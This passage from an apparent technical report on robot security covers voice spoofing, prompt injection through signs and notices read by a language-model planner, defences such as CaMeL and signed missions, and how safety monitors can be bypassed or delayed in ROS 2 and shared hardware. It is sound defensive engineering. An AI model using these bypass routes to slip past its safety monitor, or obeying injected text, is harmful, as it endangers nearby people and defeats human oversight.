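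Short utterances are especially difficult. On one set of recordings, the 18 systems had an average EER of 31.2% for half a second of speech and 4.7% for three seconds. A command such as "Take this to room 214" lasts perhaps two seconds. When voices overlapped heavily, the average EER was 17.6% in one collection and 30.0% in another.

Removing noise from the audio first can make speaker verification less accurate. *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments* (2025) tested two models with noise as loud as the speech and found equal error rates of 9.70% and 3.31%. With noise-removal software, the rates rose to 13.45% and 7.68%. Using a general audio language model instead isn't a safe alternative either. In *Cryfish* (2025), SALMONN-7B, a leading model of this kind, did little better than chance on noisy speech recorded at a distance.

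### Recordings and cloned voices

A recording or a good clone of the operator's voice should match the stored vector, so speaker verification needs to be combined with the other checks. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a voice only if it passes a synthetic-speech detector and then matches the registered speaker. The system's combined equal error rate (EER) was 2.08% on speech similar to its training data. A weighted measure of its errors, where zero is perfect, rose from 0.05 to 0.41 and 0.33 on two unfamiliar datasets.

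Replay weakens detection further because the loudspeaker, room and microphone mask the traces that speech synthesis leaves behind. Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) found in *EchoFake* that detectors trained on earlier datasets were right only 59.6% of the time on replayed audio. When they trained three detectors on a new collection that included replays, even the best had an equal error rate (EER) of 11.9% with unfamiliar voice generators and playback equipment. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a similar effect in six publicly available detectors. Replay raised the best one's EER from 10.6% to 24.8%.

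Replayed audio is still a problem for newer detectors. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product on the *EchoFake* recordings, reports that the detector caught 99.84% of synthetic speech in the original audio but only 57.62% after replay.

The same detector passed 99.37% of replayed genuine speech. That is correct for a tool that looks for synthetic voices, but such a tool offers no protection against an old recording of the operator. Catching those recordings requires replay detection, which transfers poorly between datasets. *ReplayFactor* (2026) trained models on one collection of replayed speech and tested them on another, and none scored above 41% on a measure that combines the share of replays caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

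These error rates are too high for voice alone to authorise anything serious. *AuthGlass* (2025), a study of voice authentication on smart glasses, considers voice suitable for light use but suggests a stronger method, such as a password on a paired device, for high-risk operations. A delivery robot could likewise accept a familiar voice for "go back to your charger" and require confirmation on a phone before entering a restricted area.

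A robot can also mishear a correctly identified operator. *FFASR* (2026) measured an average word error rate of 4.4% for speech close to the microphone and 41.3% for distant speech in heavy noise. AuthGuard-R's confirmation step could catch such errors if the operator reads the displayed destination before approving it.

### Identity, truth and authority

Even perfect speaker verification would establish only who spoke. If the receptionist says that the corridor is clear, her statement is still an observation, and she may be mistaken or someone may have entered the corridor since she looked.

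After the system identifies a speaker, it must also check a record of what that person may authorise, because someone may have permission to send parcels to offices but not to send the robot into the server room.

The order must also be meant for the robot. Wang and colleagues describe SELMA, a speech model that transcribes words and simultaneously detects whether they are directed at the device. This could help the robot ignore the receptionist's phone calls, but it doesn't show that she had permission to give the order.

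### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

AuthGuard-R lets the planner read untrusted text and then checks the resulting actions. Other designs for language-model agents are intended to keep untrusted text from influencing the plan.

One way is to train the model to follow instructions only from the trusted prompt. *SecPO* (2026) does this and puts untrusted data in its own message role. This may reduce the number of bad proposals, but telling instructions from data still depends on a language model, and Ye and colleagues' probes showed that writing style can easily outweigh role tags.

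CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the steps:

1. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model processes untrusted content and returns the values that the program needs. It can't carry out actions itself.
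3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, a fixed policy uses these records to allow or deny it.

For the parcel, the privileged model would plan the drive to room 214 before the camera captured the notice, so the notice couldn't add or change a step. A harder request would be "Take this to wherever Dr Lee is sitting today", because the program would have to read a room number from a door sign. A false sign could supply the wrong number without changing the plan. The policy therefore has to specify whether a value from the camera may serve as a destination, as AuthGuard-R's provenance rules do.

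According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injected instructions in AgentDojo, a test for software agents, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that this protection can fail when several agents work together, because one agent can pass on untrusted text that the next agent's privileged model reads as a trusted request. Robots that hand tasks to one another would have the same weakness unless they sent the provenance labels with their messages.

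Work on robots has mostly used other methods. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists SafeEmbodAI, which combines secure prompting, state tracking and safety validation on mobile robots. It also lists Dorzhiev's text filter, which ran on a simulated robot.

Physical robots have used simpler forms of enforcement outside the language model. A 2025 review of humanoid security, also titled *SoK*, describes how engineers generated monitors for the R1 humanoid from signed task descriptions. The monitors aborted forbidden steps in under 4 milliseconds. On TIAGo, a service robot, access rules for channels such as the speech recogniser's output blocked unauthorised commands in about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. The R1 monitors enforced prewritten task scripts, so they don't show how well a signed mission would work with a planner that chooses its steps during the task.

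### Open-ended tasks and overly broad missions

Some tasks require a robot to follow instructions it finds in its surroundings. A robot in an unfamiliar hospital may need direction signs to reach the right ward, and one that does the laundry should follow the washing label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty for software agents, which may have to learn how to use a service from its own web page. An agent that follows only some of these instructions must recognise them in the data and then judge which to follow, so it still faces part of the original problem of telling observations from authorised instructions.

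A possible compromise is to rank sources by trust, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's below them and outside data at the bottom. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that this still depends on correctly identifying instructions inside the data. The paper concludes that separation would prevent many attacks but is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

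A signed mission can leave some choices open. The hospital robot's operator could fix the ward and authorise all the public corridors, leaving the planner to choose a route by following signs. A false sign could then send the robot on a longer route, but it couldn't change the ward or lead the robot into a private office. AuthGuard-R supports this by letting the operator sign alternatives in advance, such as two corridors or several substitute containers. An attacker may be able to influence which alternative the planner picks, so every alternative the operator signs should be acceptable.

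Each rejected change also takes someone's time, which gives operators a reason to sign broader missions. If the receptionist authorises delivery to any room on the floor, the false notice about room 220 again sends the parcel to the wrong room, even though the signature is valid and the gate works as Chepuri and Srivastava proved. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about CaMeL and similar designs, whose guarantees depend on a policy that someone has to supply.

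AuthGuard-R grants only the permissions one task needs, lets them expire, and highlights privacy or physical risks on the confirmation screen. Chepuri and Srivastava report no test of whether operators notice mistakes on that screen. An operator who approves dozens of similar missions a day may well stop reading it. For routine deliveries, it may be safer to fill in most fields from a reviewed template and ask only for the parcel and the room.

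A robot can't wait for a new mission in an emergency, so AuthGuard-R lets designers authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or requesting human help, each under narrow conditions.

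## What should a robot do when an unknown voice says stop?

Someone who sees a delivery robot about to roll over a child's hand has no time to sign a mission or register a voice. A shout may be the only warning that reaches the robot in time, and it may come from a visitor who has never seen the robot before. But anyone with a loudspeaker can produce the same shout, and the robot can't reliably tell a real warning from a false one.

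A stop order does less damage than most other orders a stranger might give. A false stop in an empty corridor delays a delivery by a few minutes, which is less serious than giving the parcel to the wrong person after a false change of destination. Designers can therefore let the robot accept a stop from people whose other orders it would refuse, as crane operators already do, provided that stopping is safe.

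### Stop signals on building sites

OSHA's *Signals* (2012), part of the US workplace-safety regulator's rules for cranes, lets only one person at a time direct a crane, by hand signals or by voice, except that anyone who notices a safety problem must give a stop signal. The operator must obey that signal "irrespective of who gives it". Justice Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) have a similar rule for motorised equipment that moves materials, but it covers only stop signals from people whom the employer has let into the workplace.

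That limit matters for robots like the delivery robot, which works in a lobby that anyone can enter and has a microphone that picks up loudspeakers as well as people. A building site, by contrast, has a fence, and a crane operator can often see who is signalling. If the robot followed the crane rule, it would make more false stops than a crane does.

### What an emergency stop has to do

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, or ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). It applies to most machines, except hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Its main requirements are:

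- A single human action triggers the stop.
- The stop function works at all times and overrides every other function, without impairing other protections such as releasing a trapped person.
- The machine stays stopped until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start it moving.
- Stopping must not create new hazards, so that a person can trigger it without first weighing the consequences.

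Shouting is a single human action, but a microphone isn't a "manually actuated control device", which is how ISO defines an emergency stop device. The reset rule is also a problem, because a person must reset the stop by disengaging the device, for example by unlatching a pressed button, and a spoken word leaves no device to disengage. The European Commission, explaining the EU's Machinery Directive, adds that the control must be clearly visible and quickly accessible. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) repeals that directive.

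Speech therefore can't serve as the robot's emergency stop under the current ISO 13850, which has been under periodic review since October 2025. Designers can still add a spoken stop alongside the physical button. A spoken stop can help people who are too far from a moving robot to press its button.

### A stop-word detector outside the planner

A robot doesn't need a language model to recognise one word. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, built a small detector for ten spoken commands, including "stop", that runs on a drone's own computer:

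1. The microphone signal arrives in blocks of 100 milliseconds.
2. Software turns the last second of sound into a spectrogram, which shows how the energy in 40 frequency bands changes over time.
3. A small neural network scores the spectrogram against each command word.
4. The software averages the scores over three blocks. If a word's average stays above a threshold for two blocks in a row, the detector reports that word.

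The smallest version has about 57,000 parameters and needs 3.2 milliseconds of processor time per block. Waiting for two blocks to agree takes about 200 milliseconds, which accounts for most of the delay.

For the delivery robot, the detector would send the safety monitor a single bit, "stop" or "no stop". The wheelchair-mounted arm in *VoiceGuard* works similarly. Its detector listens constantly and signals the arm's controller directly, so a stop doesn't depend on the network or the language model. The arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last movement. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, and the tests didn't measure false alarms during ordinary conversation.

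This wiring protects the stop from planner errors. A planner that misses the word, rejects the command or crashes can't prevent or delay the stop. But the detector is a deliberate exception to isolation, because it lets an unverified sound change what the monitor does. The exception is tolerable because a sound can add a stop but can't cancel one or relax a speed limit.

The detector matches the sound of a word without authenticating the speaker, so a recording of "stop" can trigger it too. Adding speaker verification would help little, because a shouted "stop" lasts about half a second, too short to verify the speaker reliably.

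### How often detectors miss and misfire

Every such detector trades missed words against false alarms. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports a test of one on a wake phrase, the words that activate a voice assistant. It missed 4.5% of the phrases and raised a false alarm about once every two hours, while a compressed version missed 6.7% and raised one about every four hours. If a stop-word detector did as well, a robot working eight hours a day would stop needlessly two to four times a day. The detector would probably do worse, because "stop" is shorter than a wake phrase and turns up in ordinary conversation, as in "bus stop".

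Lin and colleagues set their detectors to allow one false alarm per hour of rotor noise. At that setting, the better detectors caught about 85% of commands when the voice was as loud as the rotors and about 60% when it was 10 decibels quieter. But in real recordings, noises such as alarms and footsteps triggered the detectors 25 to 50 times an hour, and nearby speech triggered them more than 100 times. Some of that speech contained real command words, and the counts cover all ten commands, so a detector for "stop" alone should trigger less often.

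Extra microphones can prevent many missed keywords. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), a detector with one microphone missed 26.7% of keywords when the noise was 10 decibels louder than the voice. Noise cancellation with several microphones cut that to 0.1%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a wake word should prevent the remaining false alarms. That makes sense for "go left" but not for "stop", because a stranger won't know the wake word. Their drone always accepts "stop", and *VoiceGuard* also needs no wake phrase for it. A stranger may instead scream, shout "Watch out!" or give a warning in another language. The person in danger would count those as misses, but none of these figures include them.

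### When is a stop worth its cost?

Suppose that failing to prevent a harm costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, and that stopping prevents the harm without causing another. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, stopping is worthwhile when:

1,000 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This gives a threshold of *p* > 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If 5% of the warnings a robot receives are genuine, the probability is about 50 times the threshold, so the robot should stop even though 19 warnings in 20 are false.

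Now suppose a second sensor checks for the hazard. It detects 99% of real hazards and raises a false alarm 2% of the time when there is none. If it stays silent, Bayes' rule gives:

*p* = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.054%

That is below the threshold, so the robot may carry on. If the sensor reports a hazard, the probability rises to about 72% and the robot should stop.

The case for carrying on holds only by a narrow margin. If the sensor detects 98% of hazards instead of 99%, the probability of a hazard when it detects nothing is 0.107%, and the robot should stop. It should also stop if 10% of warnings are genuine rather than 5%, or if one harm is as bad as 2,000 needless stops. Engineers rarely know any of these numbers accurately enough to rely on that margin.

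### When the sensor's silence means nothing

The calculation also assumes that the sensor can detect the hazard. A lidar can't detect a child's hand on the floor below its beam, so the lack of a detection is no evidence that the hand isn't there, and the probability stays at 5%.

The check's silence is just as uninformative if it receives the same false input as the planner, for example through falsified distance readings or the planner's world model. Shared input can also produce false agreement. A second language model that reads the transcript may report a hazard only because the transcript mentions one, so the probability of a hazard stays at 5% instead of rising to the 72% that an independent alarm would justify.

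The robot's ordinary distance sensor is also a poor check on a spoken warning. The action gate already stops the robot for anything that sensor detects, so if the robot is still moving, the sensor has detected nothing. Spoken warnings matter most for the hazards it has missed, so a useful check needs a different source of evidence, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, a camera pointed at the floor or the current drawn by the wheel motors.

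But "stop" doesn't name a hazard, so the monitor can't determine which measurement to use. The speaker may also have said what was wrong, but the monitor would have to process that untrusted speech to find out. Unless the sensors cover every way the robot could be hurting someone, it is safer to assume they can't detect the hazard.

### Four policies compared

The table applies the same assumptions to 1,000 warnings, 50 of them genuine and about hazards that the action gate has missed. For the policy that accepts only known voices, it also assumes that registered people give a fifth of the genuine warnings and none of the false ones. The error rate for that policy is 31.2%, the average that Shangguan and colleagues found for half a second of speech. The table leaves out missed stop words and the small loss from slowing down.

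| Policy | Harms not prevented | Needless stops | Total cost, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Ignore unverified speech | 50 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Accept only known voices | 31 | 296 | about 31,000 |
| Slow down while a sensor checks, all hazards observable | 0.5 | 19 | about 520 |
| Slow down while a sensor checks, half the hazards observable | 25.25 | 19 | about 25,300 |

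Ignoring unverified speech prevents the attack, but strangers can then help only by pressing the stop button. Accepting only known voices is nearly as bad for strangers, and an attacker can still get around it by playing a recording of a registered person.

Slowing down while a sensor checks results in the lowest loss of any policy if the sensor can observe every hazard, but about 27 times the loss of always stopping if it can observe only half of them. Slowing from 1 m/s to 0.3 m/s gives the sensor more time and cuts the delivery robot's stopping distance from 35 cm to about 5 cm, and a five-second check delays the robot by only 3.5 seconds. However, slowing down doesn't help someone whose sleeve is already caught in a wheel.

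Always stopping is therefore the best default for a wheeled robot on a level floor, since it doesn't depend on guessing what the sensors can observe. A humanoid, however, may fall if it stops mid-stride. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a controller that uses two learned estimates of whether the robot can still stop safely. It commits to the stop only if both are favourable, and otherwise damps the joints to manage the fall. A humanoid should respond to a spoken "stop" by reaching a safe state as soon as it can, which may include slowing down first.

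### A second shout from the same microphone

A monitor that weighs evidence must not treat each message as independent evidence. Suppose the second sensor has stayed silent, so the probability of a real emergency is 0.054%, and the microphone then picks up another "stop". If the monitor treats this "stop" as independent evidence that is 20 times more likely in a real emergency, the probability rises to about 1.1%, well above the threshold. An attacker could then override the sensor by playing the recording twice.

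Several microphones can't independently confirm a stop command, because they all pick up the same loudspeaker. The monitor should count all the speech it receives as one source unless it has hard-to-fake evidence that different people are speaking. Requiring several shouts before stopping would be worse, because a loudspeaker can repeat a command indefinitely, while a person in danger may manage only one word.

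### Why restarting needs more authority

A wrong restart is more dangerous than a wrong stop, which usually wastes time, because it can hurt the person whose warning stopped the robot. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) halts at the word "STOP" and stays halted until the user says "OKAY". This is convenient in a laboratory, but if an arm accepted "OKAY" from anyone, a person saying "okay" on the phone could restart it while somebody's fingers were still in the gripper.

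Safety rules for other machines make restarting harder than stopping. OSHA (2010) explains that when a crane operator stops over a safety concern, work resumes only after a qualified person finds that there is no hazard or that the hazard has been corrected. IDEC, a maker of emergency stop switches, quotes ISO 13850's requirement for a machine's instructions to include looking for the cause of a stop before resetting the emergency stop. It also sells switches that each worker can padlock, so nobody can restart the machine while another person is still inside the danger zone.

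For the delivery robot, a restart could work like this:

1. The monitor records the stop in memory that survives a reboot, and blocks all movement.
2. An authenticated person checks the robot and the area around it. Remote staff can do this only if their cameras show everything the robot could hit or trap, including the floor beside its wheels.
3. That person clears the stop with a key, a code or a signed message. The robot stays still.
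4. A separate command resumes the delivery, and the authorization gate checks that the mission hasn't expired.

The planner takes no part in the first three steps, so false text can't lead it to clear the stop. But clearing stops takes staff time. At two to four false stops a day per robot, staff would have to clear 40 to 80 stops a day for a fleet of 20, even without an attacker.

### Handling repeated false stops

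That workload creates pressure to turn the detector off. Even so, the monitor should never raise its threshold or mute the detector because of recent false stops. The cost calculation seems to favor ignoring all spoken warnings if fewer than about one in 1,000 are genuine, but an attacker could push the proportion below that by playing false warnings, and the robot would then ignore the next real one.

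The robot can change what it reports to staff, however. Steinberg and Gal warn that people who get too many false alerts learn to ignore them. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone system that alerts a user's friends when it detects sounds of distress. Its false alarms tended to come in clusters, and analysing their timing reduced 1,194 alarms to 11. A robot could similarly combine 30 stops in the same lobby into one report, as long as it still stopped every time.

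Engineers can also reduce false stops at their source. ISO 13850 deals with accidental presses by shielding or moving the button, so that the button always works. The equivalent for a microphone is to filter out the robot's own loudspeaker and train the detector on the sounds that falsely trigger it, which roughly halved the false triggers in Lin and colleagues' tests. If the stops keep coming from one place, a supervisor can search for a loudspeaker, send the robots by another route or have someone walk with them. If none of that works, the supervisor can take the robots out of service there, which means fewer deliveries but avoids having robots that keep moving when people shout at them to stop.

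## How is the monitor kept separate in software and hardware?

A shouted "stop" helps only if the monitor gets processor time to act on it and no other program can keep driving the motors. Engineers therefore have to control which programs can command the motors, what the planner can send to the monitor, and which hardware the planner and monitor share.

### The path of a motor command in ROS 2

A program in ROS 2 is a *node*, and nodes exchange messages through named channels called *topics*. Any node that subscribes to a topic receives whatever other nodes publish there. Speed commands for a wheeled robot usually travel on a topic called /cmd_vel. On Dorzhiev's simulated TurtleBot3, a command took this path:

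1. A text-recognition node published the words on an object's label.
2. The planner's node received them and passed them to the language model, which returned one of a few fixed action labels.
3. Ordinary code converted that label into a speed and published it to /cmd_vel.
4. The robot's wheel driver subscribed to /cmd_vel and turned the wheels.

An action gate belongs between the last two steps. On the delivery robot, the planner's node could publish proposed speeds to a new topic. The monitor would check each one and publish approved speeds to /cmd_vel.

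This change alone doesn't prevent commands from bypassing the monitor, because ROS 2 by default lets any node publish to any topic. Suppose a technician leaves an old test node running that copies the planner's speeds straight to /cmd_vel 100 times a second. When someone steps in front of the robot, the monitor publishes a speed of zero 20 times a second. If the wheel driver acts on the newest message, a copied speed replaces each zero within 10 ms. The stop is in force at most a fifth of the time, and the robot keeps moving towards the person even though the monitor's decisions were all correct.

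### Closing the bypass

DDS, the messaging layer under ROS 2, has an optional security mode that authenticates nodes and controls what each may publish. Engineers can use this mode to let only the monitor publish to /cmd_vel. The distance sensor's topic needs the same protection. Dorzhiev calls authenticated DDS a straightforward remedy but notes that robots usually still run without it.

If the planner's computer has a USB connection to the motor drive, a program there can bypass ROS 2 and its access control on topics. The monitor's output should therefore be the only path to the drive, or the monitor should control whether the drive can move the motors at all. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second option for industrial robots. Its monitor, the Safe IO Cell, controls the electrical lines for the motor-enable circuit, the brakes and the emergency stop. It doesn't relay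 motor commands, so it can halt the robot whatever commands the drives receive. A monitor that controls only these lines can't slow the robot down gently, which is one reason to keep an action gate in the command path as well.

The monitor can also crash, and a wheel driver that holds the last speed it received would then keep going at 1 m/s. A *watchdog* is a timer that stops the motors unless a valid message resets it in time. With a timeout of 200 ms, the delivery robot would travel 20 cm before the timer ran out and another 25 cm while braking. The watchdog should run in the drive or on a separate chip, with its own clock, and only the monitor's messages should reset it. If the planner's messages could reset it too, the robot would keep moving after the monitor had failed.

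A watchdog detects missing messages but not wrong ones. If the monitor's checking code freezes while its communication code keeps sending the last approval, the watchdog's timer never runs out. Engineers can guard against this by having the checking code put the sequence number of the latest lidar scan it checked in each approval. If the checking code freezes, the approvals repeat the same number and the watchdog ignores them.

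These measures are of little use if the monitor approves a command merely because the planner chose it. Dorzhiev points out that false sensor data defeats this kind of monitor, because the planner issues the command that would be right if the data were true. The logs also look normal, since each movement has an apparent reason.

### What the planner may send

For the delivery robot's action gate, a narrow interface without free text could look like this:

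| Field | Accepted values | Response to any other value |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Drive or hold | Discard the message |
| Forward speed | −0.3 to 1 m/s | Discard the message |
| Turning rate | −1 to 1 radian per second | Discard the message |
| Message number | Higher than the last one | Discard the message |
| Age | Up to 100 ms | Discard the message |
| Checksum | Matches the contents | Discard the message |
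| No valid message for 150 ms | | Fallback controller stops the robot |

A range check that accepts only speeds between −0.3 and 1 m/s would also discard "not a number", a special value that a software fault can produce. Every ordinary comparison with this value is false, so a check that only rejects speeds above 1 m/s would let it through.

Yen and colleagues protect the messages between their partitions with a checksum, a rising sequence number and a timestamp. The receiver drops a corrupted message and waits for another copy, but repeated corruption leads to a safe stop. A late message first moves the robot into a restricted mode. If messages stop arriving and retries fail, the Safe IO Cell takes control of the motors. They leave systematic fault-injection tests to future work, so it is unclear how reliably the design catches these errors.

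Their checksum, CRC-32C, is designed to detect accidental errors. Anyone who can write a false message can also calculate the matching checksum, so a link that an attacker might reach needs a message authentication code computed with a secret key. Timestamps supplied by the planner's computer are also unreliable, because a wrong clock can make an old command look new. The monitor could instead send a fresh number each cycle, require the planner's side to return it, and measure the delay on its own clock.

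The software on both sides of the interface must also interpret the numbers in the same way. Zheng and colleagues want the interface between a learned component and the software that checks it to specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid, its uncertainty and its source. It should also have an explicit value for "unknown". For example, if dirt covers part of the lidar, the sensor software should report that direction as unknown instead of giving the maximum range, and the monitor should treat it as blocked.

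Authority isolation, which keeps the planner from changing the monitor's settings, can conflict with how people use robots. Using the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218-2, Yen and colleagues rate force limits and motor-control gains as the riskiest settings to adjust, because they strongly affect safety and people change them often. They address this with a service that lets a technician change such values with ordinary ROS-style commands. The service checks each change against declared limits, applies either the whole change or none of it, and keeps the last good values if the check fails.

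The service was designed for people to use, but a planner with access to its commands could use it too. False text might then lead the planner to raise a force limit to the highest value the service allows. On a robot with a language-model planner, the service should therefore require credentials that the planner's node doesn't have.

### Four levels of separation

A monitor with a well-designed interface can still fail along with the planner if both depend on the same hardware. The table compares four places to run the monitor and shows what it would typically still share with the planner in each.

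| Where the monitor runs | Memory | Processor time | Power and clock | Network | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another process | Own address space, but the same memory chips | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Another partition | Own fixed region, but the same memory chips | Own cores on the same chip | Shared | Shared or assigned to one partition | Shared or assigned to one partition |
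| Another processor on its own board | Separate | Separate | Own clock, usually the same battery | Usually shared | Often shared |
| Safety controller wired to the drives | Separate | Separate | Own clock, usually the same battery | Not needed for a stop | Own sensors |

The monitor can run in a separate process from the planner. The operating system prevents one process from writing to another's memory, so a planner crash needn't crash the monitor. But both depend on the same operating system. If a language model uses up the memory, Linux may free some by killing another process, possibly the monitor. ROS 2 programs on Linux can also respond late, because ROS 2 doesn't schedule work by deadline and requests memory while running, and standard Linux makes no real-time guarantees (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, *ROSGuard*, 2025).

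A *separation kernel* or partitioning hypervisor is a small layer of software that divides a computer into fixed compartments. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) distinguishes *spatial partitioning*, which stops software in one compartment from altering another's code or private data, from *temporal partitioning*, which stops it from affecting another's access to shared resources. The survey's examples include VxWorks 653 and PikeOS, commercial systems built largely on a scheme from avionics.

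Yen and colleagues used Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor that gives each partition its own processor cores, memory and devices. They measured the timing of a robot arm's control messages, which should go out every millisecond, while camera and other software ran on the same chip. Partitioning reduced the worst deviation from 322 to 33 microseconds and the standard deviation from 12.6 to 2.0 microseconds.

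That is a large improvement for an arm whose joints must move in step, but it would barely matter to the delivery robot, which at 1 m/s moves a third of a millimetre in 322 microseconds. Neither set-up missed a whole cycle. The experiment tested only one kind of workload and measured only timing, so it doesn't show whether the Safe IO Cell would stop the arm after a real fault.

Partitions on one chip still share its power supply, clock and heat. If running the language model heats the chip until the processor slows down, the monitor slows down too. Altonaga Puente and colleagues also note that partitioning reduces interference between programs but doesn't eliminate it.

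The monitor can run on a second board with its own memory and operating system, so the planner can't use up the monitor's computing time. A second processor on the *same* chip, such as the real-time core on the chip that Yen and colleagues used, provides less separation because the two processors usually share power and main memory. Even separate boards may share a network, in which case a flood of camera data could delay the lidar readings sent to the monitor. If they share a single lidar, a fault in it would give both computers wrong readings.

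**A safety controller wired to the drives** reads its own sensors and has a direct line to the brakes or the motor-enable circuit, so it can stop the robot when the network is down. The controller and the planner's computer still usually share one battery, and a surge of current to the motors could reset both at once. The wiring should let the motors run only while the controller supplies a signal, so that if the controller loses power, the signal stops and the wheeled robot brakes.

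A block diagram doesn't show which level a design has reached. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a separate safety system to an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial wheeled robot, for inspections in a nuclear environment. The safety system stops the robot when it gets too close to an obstacle, and they formally verified that it meets this requirement. But a design split into two subsystems could be at any of the four levels, and a proof about the stopping logic doesn't show that the processor will run it in time.

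### How a language model can delay the monitor

Language models put an unusually heavy load on memory because they read nearly all their weights from it for each token they generate. A model with eight billion weights of half a byte each reads about 4 GB per token, or 40 GB a second at ten tokens a second. On most robot computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share the same memory, so these reads can delay a program running on a different processor.

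In *EdgePace*, Mei, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of memory traffic and computation separately. They ran software that processed four camera streams on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots and similar devices, with a deadline of 33 ms per frame. A background task that kept the graphics processor busy with calculations had almost no effect, but one that produced constant memory traffic made the camera software miss 72.8% of its deadlines. A real language model with 1.5 billion parameters made it miss 18.3%.

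Another test used a simulated robot arm that followed a moving target. The computer had to process a new image with depth data every 50 ms and finish within 40 ms. It met every deadline when no language model was running. The table shows the share of deadlines missed with a language model on the same computer, first with no special scheduling and then with EdgePace, which pauses the model when the sensor software is at risk of running late.

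| Computer | Model | Missed deadlines, no special scheduling | Missed deadlines, EdgePace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 4.5% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| Jetson Thor | Qwen3-8B | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| Jetson Thor | Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.0% | 7.5% |

At 20 images a second, a miss rate of 23% means four or five late results every second. After each one, the arm's controller had to use an older position of the target. A monitor in the same situation would be using an outdated position for a person.

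The results can't be used to rank the computers, because the more powerful ones processed larger images. The problem is probably also smaller for a simple monitor than these results suggest, because lidar readings take up far less memory than images, and the simulated images had to be rendered, which a real camera wouldn't require. The tests didn't include measurements of a safety monitor's own delay, so engineers would have to measure it on the actual robot.

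Average memory traffic is a poor predictor of missed deadlines. When Mei and colleagues used a warning threshold of 28 GB a second for the camera task, it caught only 45% of the missed deadlines, and 94% of its warnings were false. Short bursts can cause a delay without raising the average much. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes another source of bursts on the AGX Orin, where image processors and USB controllers compete with the graphics processor for memory.

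A monitor that shares an AI accelerator with the language model may have to wait for the model. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a motor controller and an eight-billion-parameter model on one accelerator. When the accelerator had to finish each of the model's operations before starting anything else, the controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory for the weights reduced this only to 72%, because the controller still had to wait for long operations to finish. The misses disappeared when the researchers also split those operations into short slices, let the controller go first at each break, and replaced word-by-word decisions with a single pass through a smaller model.

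Schedulers like these reduce the delay but become part of the trusted computing base. EdgePace can't interrupt work that the graphics processor has already started, and in 1% of pauses that work took more than about 3 to 4 ms to finish. ROSGuard similarly pauses less important ROS 2 nodes when they exceed a memory budget. It reacts within 0.2 ms, but it is itself a ROS 2 program running on Linux, so an operating-system crash would disable it and everything it protects. It also measures traffic from ordinary processor cores, but a language model usually runs on the graphics processor.

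For the delivery robot's stopping rule, a separate chip is simpler. The rule needs a few multiplications for each lidar reading, which a cheap microcontroller can do without an accelerator or a scheduler. A monitor that recognises people in camera images needs much more computing power, so designers are more tempted to run it on the planner's computer. They could then run the image-based checks on the shared computer and keep the basic distance check on the microcontroller. If an image result arrived late, the robot would have less context but could still brake.

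### What standards and EU law require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. Yen and colleagues describe *freedom from interference* as a fundamental requirement of such standards when software of different importance runs on one platform. In a robot, this means a fault in the planner must not stop the monitor from working correctly.

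They also apply the standard's *black channel* principle to messages. Designers assume the connection may corrupt, lose, delay, repeat or reorder messages, and they make the two endpoints detect all these errors. Safety messages can then cross an ordinary network without engineers having to certify every switch and cable. Yen and colleagues call their design "IEC 61508-aligned", which is their description and not a certification.

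In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that covers workplace risks. A document from the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same date and notes that the Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland too. Several requirements in the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, bear directly on a monitor:

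- Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and only an intentional action may adjust them.
- If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.
- Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly, its settings must not change in an uncontrolled way, and nothing may block a stop that someone has already ordered.
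- During such an interruption, protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command.

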